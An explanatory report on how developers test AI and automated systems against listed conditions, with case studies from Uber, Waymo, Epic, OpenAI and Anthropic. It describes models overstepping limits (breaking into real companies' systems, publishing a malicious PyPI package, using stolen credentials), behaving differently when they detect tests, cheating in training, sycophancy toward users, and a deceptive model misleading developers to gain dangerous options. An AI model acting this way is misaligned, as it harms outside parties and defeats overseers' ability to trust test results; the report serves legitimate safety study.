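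Anthropic's researchers built 12 simulated scenarios that tended to provoke this. Another model graded the reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The researchers compared two versions of Claude Mythos 5 that shared the first part of their training. One then trained in more "alignment environments", tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The other version became the released model.

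| Version | Mean score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Common starting point | 5.2 |
| With more alignment environments | 2.8 |
| Released model | 4.1 |

Because the researchers kept the scenarios out of training, the lower score suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to handle particular tasks. But 12 scenarios is a small sample. Two of them scoring 1 instead of 9 would be enough to produce a gap as large as the one between the two final versions. The released model's training also added penalties for asking unnecessary questions, so the environments may not explain the whole difference.

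Anthropic left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and Anthropic employees found the version trained without them more usable. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake.

Later models provide weaker support. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had mean scores of about 1.7 and 1.6 on the same kind of test, although Anthropic did not closely track biased reasoning while training them. The company attributes the improvement to better training environments in general, but many other things changed between models.

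Bad behavior can carry over too, so a flaw in a training task can do harm in situations that nobody connected with it. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation, this version attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models in the comparison did.

### Variety in a list may matter more than its length

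These studies suggest that the variety of a list matters more than its length. Larger random portions of ImageNet did not make classifiers more robust, while more diverse collections sometimes did. A thousand more chat prompts might have revealed little about how Qwen would use a tool to wire money. Anthropic's result is consistent with this, but it cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because the better version was trained in environments that were both more numerous and more diverse.

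For the invoice agent, 20 conditions spread across scanned documents, bank delays, withdrawn approvals and long runs would probably be more informative than 50 that nearly all concern scanned documents. The shorter list would be more likely to reveal whether the agent behaves well only in a familiar kind of situation.

A developer can check how much good behavior carries over by leaving out whole groups of conditions and then testing on them. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes a version of this for comparing agents, which is to rank them on every group of tasks but one, check whether the ranking holds on the group left out, and repeat for each group. Leaving out individual tasks at random is a much easier test, because similar tasks remain. The paper cites a contest in which teams' rankings on public and hidden tests had a correlation of 0.69 for planning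 but −0.13 for carrying out tasks. The second comparison included only 13 teams, too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation.

The invoice company could sort its conditions into ten families, let engineers fix failures in nine, and see whether the agent also improves on the tenth. If failures in the tenth fall by half, the fixes are probably teaching the agent something general. If failures there don't fall at all, the company has little reason to expect the fixes to help with a condition nobody listed. A good result would still be weaker evidence than it seems, because someone thought of all ten families, and an unlisted condition may be unlike any of them.

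## Whether a model behaves in a test as it would in the real condition

A developer can put the right condition on the list and still be unable to test it. Suppose the invoice company writes down "the agent can send money to an account that nobody checks". Engineers build a simulated bank with such an account, and the agent never misuses it. If the agent could tell that the bank was simulated, the test may not show how it would behave with real money.

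Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is hard to observe. A model may be able to tell tests from real use when asked, yet not make that distinction while working. It may also detect the difference without mentioning it.

### How well models can tell tests from real use

Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a full transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. A monitor searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that the model was in a safety test. Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work. The ranges below cover different groups of tests.

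| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model states that it is in a safety test | 1.2–26.8% (safety tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

If a model misbehaved only in conversations it would classify as real, these tests would catch it in at most 1.1% of runs, although it might misbehave in nearly 95% of real conversations.

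GPT-5.2 could tell it was being tested as easily on OpenAI's unpublished tests as on public ones. It seemed to rely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Replaying real conversations removes most of these clues. On all three measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones. However, this comparison used openings from GPT-5.2's own conversations, while a developer forecasting a new model's behavior has only conversations with an older model.

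*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this difference could matter. The researchers had six models judge one another's real coding sessions, and every judge rated the sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most real. Which model had written a session explained about 11% of the variation in the scores, and the effect remained when the researchers replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which is easy for a developer but may not be for an outside auditor.

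Li and colleagues also compared 12 models on 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript and used the share of "test" answers as that transcript's score. If one picks a test and a real conversation at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the test the higher score about 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the weakest models and 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

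These scores measure what models can do when asked, so they may overstate how often models think about tests unprompted. They could also be too low if a model answers dishonestly, and nobody has ruled that out.

Counting how often a model says it suspects a test probably underestimates how often it detects one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found in each a signal that separated test questions from ordinary chat better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to one set of test questions contained no hint that it suspected a test, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which replies contained one. The signal may partly reflect other differences between test questions and chat, such as their subjects. Still, a monitor that reads only what a model writes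 could miss a distinction the model makes internally.

### How suspecting a test changes behavior

A model that recognizes a test may behave as it would otherwise. If its behavior does change, some evidence suggests that it improves. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduced it.

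*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that found a similar effect in one recent model. The researcher gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

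In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long agent tasks worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

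The gap was largest in models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning it would heed in real use. This may also help explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line revealed that the task was a benchmark and hinted at what it measured.

Anthropic found something similar when it replayed part of a real security incident with Claude Opus 4.7. The model acted against an outside company's system in 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed the company was a long-established business barely changed the rate (67%). A banner saying access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. This model's behavior depended much more on permission than on whether the target was real.

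A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is a little worse than its test results. Developers have to measure the size and direction of the effect, and they don't always publish those measurements. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But the report gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made.

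### A simulated replication of a real incident

Anthropic faced the same problem when it tried to recreate a 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site during a security exercise. In the recreated exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of text that it could reach only by going beyond its assigned systems. An automated auditor simulated the internet and the people on it.

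Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. The latter two did much better than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually bad. The older Claude Opus 4.6 took such actions in only 21% of runs.

Anthropic hesitates to generalize from these rates, mainly because the models acted harmfully only after correctly writing that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it treated the computer systems as real but the people or companies it met as bots or actors. A language model wrote the simulated people's messages, which could read as machine-written and may have revealed the test.

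The auditor also tried to provoke misbehavior, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permissions, as this exercise did.

If a model does harm only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the test makes it look more dangerous than it is. But a model may conclude this too easily. During the real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation when it was not. Anthropic suggests that models may lean toward this belief when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. A test that a model correctly recognizes can't measure how often it would make this mistake in the real world.

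Outside testers have had similar trouble telling what models believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models tried to hack third parties when British government researchers gave them internet access during safety tests. The researchers were not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

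### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Developers can make simulations more convincing, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to its automated auditing tool, added measures to do this. But according to one argument, even a test that looks realistic will differ from the most worrying real conditions in at least one way. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* calls this difference the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. The argument has five steps.

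1. A test of a model that nobody yet trusts has to be harmless, so developers limit what the model can do. The simulated bank moves no money.
2. The conditions that worry developers most are those in which the model could do serious harm.
3. The test therefore differs from those conditions in whether harm is possible. Removing that difference would make the test itself dangerous.
4. A capable model may notice the difference even if everything else looks right.
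5. If its behavior depends on that difference, it could pass every test and still do harm in use.

A list of deployment conditions can specify whether serious harm is possible, but developers can safely test a model only in conditions where serious harm is not possible.

The same problem affects attempts to measure evaluation awareness. To learn whether an untrusted model can recognize dangerous conditions, researchers would have to place it in some, because otherwise the "real use" in their experiment is another harmless test.

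The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the broader problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer whose agent pays an invoice twice can apologize, recover the money and fix the agent. But if an AI system used an opportunity to seize control from people, its developers might not get a second attempt.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model that behaved well in tests could behave badly later. It might have behaved well in order to gain access to more dangerous options. Or it might have hidden nothing, but act differently once it has options it never had before, as some people do when they gain power. Carlsmith considers the deceptive case harder, because a model that deliberately misleads its developers also makes their evidence unreliable.

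### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people often trust someone to behave well in a situation they have never seen that person face. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend would not commit murder given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. A developer also needs a system to behave well only in the dangerous conditions it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. The comparison with a friend is limited because developers understand much less about how an AI system reaches its decisions than people understand about how a friend does. But developers can observe the system's behavior in far more situations than anyone could arrange for a friend.

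Developers can also study how well good behavior holds up under other changes. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that has learned not to press a button that would give it more computing power. Its developers can't test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, but they can leave fans of several other teams out of training and then check that the system still doesn't press the button around them. If it passes, they have little reason to expect it to press the button around Dolphins fans. Leaving out one family of the invoice agent's conditions applies the same idea. Carlsmith accepts that the method works only if the model isn't misleading its developers, and that the move from safe to dangerous conditions may be unlike any change they can test in advance.

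Another option is to convince a model that harm is possible when it isn't. Carlsmith doubts that this will work reliably on a system more capable than its testers, since a convincing fake may be much harder to make than to detect. Researchers might learn to change a model's beliefs by altering its internal activity instead of building an elaborate false world around it. Carlsmith thinks this could help but would not rely on it. If developers keep retraining a model until their tests stop finding deception, they may only teach it to hide the deception better. That is less likely if they use a detection method only to check the model and never to train it.

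*Bounding eval awareness* proposes replacing the untrusted model with a team of human experts, helped by AI. They would work in two kinds of environment, one as harmless as a test and one with real access to computers and the internet. The experts would try to tell which was which, and researchers would train a classifier on records of their work to do the same. If neither the experts nor the classifier could tell the environments apart, a model of roughly human ability probably couldn't either.

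This is safer than giving the model real access, but it would be expensive, and it applies only to models that are no better than the experts at recognizing a test. Models can already infer a surprising amount about who wrote a text, and they might use this skill to decide where to look for evidence. A reader of the proposal also points out that a model in wide use might encounter a billion situations, and that a single one that looked too complex to be a test could be enough to convince it that it wasn't being tested. No affordable number of trials can show how real the most convincing of those situations would look.

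Developers can aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, instead of hiding tests from it. Anthropic asks for this in its published guidelines for Claude, and developers can partly check it by running the same task with and without a statement that it is a test, as in the Fable experiment. A large difference in behavior would be a clear warning, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because both versions are harmless and the model might recognize both as tests.

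### Which systems and failures the argument affects

The safe-to-dangerous argument has little force for an image classifier. The classifier labels a picture without working out whether anyone will act on the label. Engineers can also test it safely on real photographs. Simulated fog may not look like real fog, but they can check by photographing real fog. The same is true of the sepsis model, which engineers can run on hospital records without affecting any patient's treatment.

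Developers can test a chatbot that writes a single reply by giving it a real conversation and keeping the reply from reaching anyone. Its input can then be almost the same as in real use, but it may still reason about whether it is in a test.

The argument is strongest for an agent that reasons about its situation and acts over many steps, because a harmless test has to simulate the consequences of the agent's actions. The simulated tools that Williams and colleagues built fooled another model, but a more capable agent might notice signs of simulation that this model missed.

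Even for such an agent, some test results are more trustworthy than others. If the invoice agent pays twice because the bank confirms late, it has probably misunderstood what happened, and it is likely to make the same mistake whether or not it suspects a test. But whether it would hide the double payment from its manager may depend on whether it thinks the manager is real.

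## Real failures and whether their conditions could have been listed

Researchers choose the conditions in their experiments, so experiments can't show which conditions developers overlook in practice. When a deployed system fails, though, investigators can compare the conditions its developer had written down or tested with those the system encountered. Five cases, involving a self-driving car, a fleet of robotaxis, a hospital alert, a chatbot and several AI agents, have enough public information for this comparison.

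Developers rarely publish their full lists, so the evidence of what they considered comes from design rules, test results and their own explanations. This evidence can help show whether each condition was missed because the list lacked an attribute or a value, because a combination went untested, or because the developers were wrong about the actual conditions.

### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

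On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes Uber's written limits for the tests in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The cars could drive in any lighting at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The road in Tempe was dry and lit, and the car approached the woman at about 44 mph, so the conditions were within Uber's limits.

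The software predicted where people and vehicles would go partly by assigning each one a likely goal, such as continuing along its lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each switch, it discarded the record of where she had been. It often treated her as stationary, or as a vehicle or bicycle traveling along the next lane. It did not determine that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

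This failure was mainly due to a missing value. The designers had considered a pedestrian's position relative to a crosswalk, but according to the NTSB, their design made no allowance for jaywalkers. A combination of conditions made the omission worse, since the software might have coped with someone crossing away from a crosswalk if its classification of the pedestrian had stayed the same.

Uber trained the human operators who supervised its cars to expect jaywalkers, but it did not design the software to account for them. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block.

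Driving on real roads had not solved the problem either. Uber's test cars had already traveled that route about 50,000 times. The company's records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, across all its test locations, include none in which a test car hit a pedestrian. By the rule of three, 50,000 trips without such a crash would be consistent with a rate as high as about one in 17,000 trips. Operators could also take over before an encounter became a crash, so a count of crashes could hide the weakness.

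Uber's design relied on the operator in an emergency. If avoiding a crash required hard braking, the software waited one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If the strongest braking it was allowed to use still couldn't prevent the crash, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The operator in Tempe was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

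This part of the failure came from a wrong belief about the actual conditions. Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road, and a camera inside the car pointed at her, but the company did too little to check that its operators were paying attention. Adding jaywalkers to the software's design would not have fixed that.

A simpler safeguard might have saved the woman without either correction. Volvo had built an automatic emergency brake into the car, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they support the case for a backup that does not depend on the main system's predictions.

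Uber later changed its software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep a record of an object's earlier positions. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. That version recognized the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. It included many other changes, so the result can't show how much accounting for jaywalkers helped on its own.

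### A blackout and a queue of robotaxis

On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark signals. Its robotaxis treat them as four-way stops and sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

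Too many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at once. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number and the remote workers fell behind. Some cars waited at intersections for a response, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

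An example shows why the problem could appear suddenly. Suppose the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If a small outage produces 15 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. If a larger one produces 30, the number of unanswered requests grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes. The queue's growth eventually slows because waiting cars make no new requests, but by then they are blocking streets.

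A test with one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they worked well in smaller outages. The company had experience with outages but not with one that affected so many cars, so the gap was a missing value. If its engineers had described only what surrounds a single car, the gap would be a missing attribute, because the description would not have included the number of other cars asking for help.

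Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually continued by itself.

The consequences look more serious in the city's records. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it apparently on hold.

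SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout itself. But it argues that such an event was foreseeable, because earthquakes and widespread power failures will happen whether a company calls them "edge cases" or "novel challenges". There had also been a specific warning in June 2025, when dispatchers had to call the hotline five times during an emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

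Koopman, the self-driving safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. On this view, testing the cars under more conditions would have been less useful than asking how many remote workers the company would need if all the cars needed help at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes address blackouts, but a fleet can get stuck for other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks show. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. An alert about dark signals would probably not have helped. A broader entry,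 such as "many cars are stuck in one area for any reason", would have covered both events.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

The third case is a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to hospitals. Before the pandemic, hundreds of US hospitals used the model's first version to alert staff to patients who might have sepsis. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had reported that at three sites, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it between 76% and 83% of the time. The combined estimate from outside studies was 65%, so three sites were probably too few to represent the variety of hospitals that would use the model.

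*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts a sepsis model issued in the third week before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case with the number in the third week after it.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
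| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Hospitals had canceled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains some of the increase in the last row. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have been only 14% of the 6,634 remaining patients. The rest of the increase must have come from newly ill patients, from the model responding differently to them, or both.

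Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A coauthor of that paper chaired the committee that made the decision. Wong and colleagues are more cautious because they didn't measure whether the alerts were correct. Many of the patients were in danger, so an accurate model might also have produced more alerts.

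Even correct alerts could have caused trouble, because hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial sepsis, which may need different treatment from COVID-19. Staff also had limited time, and Karandeep Singh, who worked on both papers, points out in University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. As with Waymo's remote workers, a system that can handle cases when they arrive separately can fail when many need attention at once.

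Epic's tests probably missed an attribute, namely which diseases were circulating. Nothing in the published record suggests that Epic varied it. When Epic released the model in 2018, someone could have listed "a new disease gives many patients a fever", though not COVID-19 by name. Engineers could have tested part of that condition by adding fever to the records of patients without sepsis and counting the extra alerts, but they could not have known which other symptoms to add.

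The checklist that Finlayson and colleagues published after the first year of the pandemic includes new diseases and other unexpected events. They recommend fairly specific steps for most changes on the list, such as checking a model's results when a hospital buys new equipment. For new diseases, they recommend monitoring, listening to clinicians, and then switching off or retraining the model, depending on the cause. This entry is useful mainly as a reminder that a hospital needs someone watching the model and a way to stop its alerts.

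Epic now offers a version of the model that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version at four health systems. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the original. But at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Adjusting the model this way helps with differences between hospitals, but past records contain no examples of a disease that hasn't appeared yet.

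### A chatbot that agreed too much

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the oversight in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. Before release, its usual behavior and safety tests had generally gone well, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive, a decision it later called wrong.

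OpenAI's published guidelines said that models should avoid sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. As at Uber, people in one part of the company knew about a problem that another part did not test for.

The most obvious gap was in OpenAI's list of failures, since no test counted excessive agreement as one. But there was also a gap in the conditions. To test for sycophancy, an engineer can ask the same question several times and change only what the user seems to believe or want to hear. For example, one user might be excited about quitting their job to sell a doubtful invention, and another might be worried about it. If the model encourages the first and warns the second, it is probably agreeing with whatever each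 user says. The user's opinion is therefore an attribute, and the release tests apparently didn't vary it systematically.

The way people used ChatGPT had also changed gradually. OpenAI wrote that people had begun asking it for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. Flattery does little harm when someone asks about a recipe, but it could be dangerous when they ask whether to stop taking a medicine. A list that was adequate when people mostly asked for facts and help with writing could have become inadequate without any single event to prompt a revision.

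The trial with real users didn't expose the sycophancy, because it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like agreement. It could have exposed the problem only if someone had also checked the answers for excessive agreement. The same preference for agreement may have helped make the update sycophantic, because the update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this signal had weakened the main one that kept sycophancy in check.

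OpenAI's early view was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have together caused the model's sycophancy. The company had tested the combined model before releasing it, but not for sycophancy. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

### Agents told they had no internet access

In the most recent case, Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, knew this was false.

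Anthropic described three incidents in July 2026 and added a fourth in September.

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name as the target. It did so in four separate runs, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public source of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so that it was available, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database.
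- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, the company thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. According to this diagnosis, people had set up the exercises incorrectly, and the models had sensibly believed the instructions. It was encouraging that the newest model had stopped by itself.

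By September, Anthropic had changed its first diagnosis, which relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Further experiments had cast doubt on that evidence. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed single pieces of evidence from the incident to other copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

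Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is the biased reasoning it measured in its training comparison. The other is recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model carried on with the attack in most reruns.

If the incidents were only an operational failure, the gap was a wrong belief about the actual conditions, and the remedy is to check that test environments are isolated. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. If the models were also misaligned, a second gap was that Anthropic had never tested this combination of conditions, in which a security exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

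Each part of that combination was familiar. Security exercises often include realistic details, such as a realistic target. Anthropic had also seen milder forms of both kinds of misbehavior. Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running programs for login details. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "no" to "the exercise has a permitted solution" would have produced half of the combination. It is less clear whether the team would have thought to add a network that was not really isolated.

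Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run has ended. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to the same mistaken conclusion, that the environment was simulated. But the company's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior, and the filters that block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the first three incidents.

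Anthropic has added several conditions to its pre-release tests. In one, an exercise is faulty and its only solution lies outside the permitted systems. In others, the model can't finish its task without probing or breaking out of its restricted environment. Another imitates part of an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic expects its tests to still have other gaps.

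### The five cases compared

The table includes the clearest sign that each developer, or others in its field, had before the failure.

| Case | Considered or tested beforehand | What happened in use | Gap | Earlier sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Speed, roads, weather, pedestrians near crosswalks | A woman crossed elsewhere while the operator looked away | Missing value; wrong belief about the operator | Operators' training covered jaywalkers |
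| Waymo, 2025 | Dark signals and smaller outages | Too many cars asked for help at once | Missing value | Waymo's hotline failed in an emergency six months earlier |
| Epic, 2020 | Accuracy at three sites | A new disease filled hospitals with very ill patients | Probably a missing attribute | A flu-tracking product had missed the swine flu epidemic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | General behavior, safety and users' reactions | The model agreed too readily, including on personal matters | Missing attribute, and no measure of the failure | Guidelines ruled out sycophancy, and testers were uneasy |
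| Anthropic, 2026 | Security exercises thought to be isolated | Models had internet access and sometimes no permitted solution | Wrong belief; untested combination | Earlier models had shown milder forms of the behavior |

Experts at the time could have thought of all these conditions, even the pandemic, which belonged to a familiar class of events. More often, the knowledge existed but didn't reach the people who could act on it. Uber's trainers knew about jaywalkers, and OpenAI's researchers knew about sycophancy. A developer could reduce this problem with fairly little effort by comparing its test list with its training manuals, complaint records and research plans.

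A longer list of surroundings would not always have been enough. Waymo and the hospitals also needed to consider how many cases would need human attention at once. Uber and Anthropic needed to check that a condition they relied on was true, and OpenAI needed to measure a different kind of failure.

### Hindsight

These conditions look easy to list partly because we now know what happened. Before 2020, someone reviewing the sepsis model could have written "a new disease causes fever", but could just as reasonably have written "a heat wave raises patients' temperatures", "a shortage changes which antibiotics doctors prescribe" or "a new thermometer gives higher readings". With 500 such entries and money to test only 50, the reviewer might well have left the new disease untested.

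Under a stricter standard, a condition is foreseeable only if someone had recorded it, or something very close to it, before the failure. Uber's case meets this standard most clearly, because its training already covered jaywalkers. OpenAI's case meets it for the type of failure. Waymo had a warning about its hotline but not about its cars' confirmation requests. Anthropic had seen each part of the condition, but apparently not the combination. The sepsis case fits the standard least well, because an earlier epidemic had shown only that a new disease could disrupt a different kind of health software.

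Even a written warning can make a failure look more predictable than it was. After a failure, investigators look for documents that mention its cause and have little reason to look for warnings about things that never happened. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 worries, and 20 of them later turn into serious failures. An investigator who studies those 20 failures will find an earlier warning every time and may conclude that the company ignored obvious dangers. But someone picking a warning at random beforehand would have had only a 2% chance of choosing one that mattered.

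This objection is weaker when the condition was common or the remedy was easy. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so Uber's engineers didn't need to pick jaywalking out of 1,000 remote possibilities. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the update with little extra work, since it was already studying the problem. Preparing a sepsis model for an unknown disease would have been much harder.

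Anthropic's two reports show another way hindsight can mislead. In July, the company knew how the incidents had ended but was wrong about an important part of the cause. Anyone classifying the case that month would have recorded only a wrong belief about internet access. It took weeks of experiments to find the untested combination. Developers of other systems can't always rerun a failure with altered evidence, so some classifications in older accident reports may be just as incomplete.

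### Failures that leave no record

When a list prevents an accident, there is usually no public record of it. If Uber's engineers had included jaywalkers in 2017, the woman in Tempe might have crossed safely, and no agency would have written a report about it. As with chemical plants, the failures that remain after engineers have used a list are a biased sample of the dangers they faced, so five failures can't show how often lists prevent harm.

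Waymo's handling of dark traffic signals is a rare exception. The company counted more than 7,000 crossings, so there is some public evidence that its cars usually handled this listed condition. But Waymo published the figure only because something else had gone wrong that day, and hardly anyone would have asked about a few broken signals on an ordinary day.

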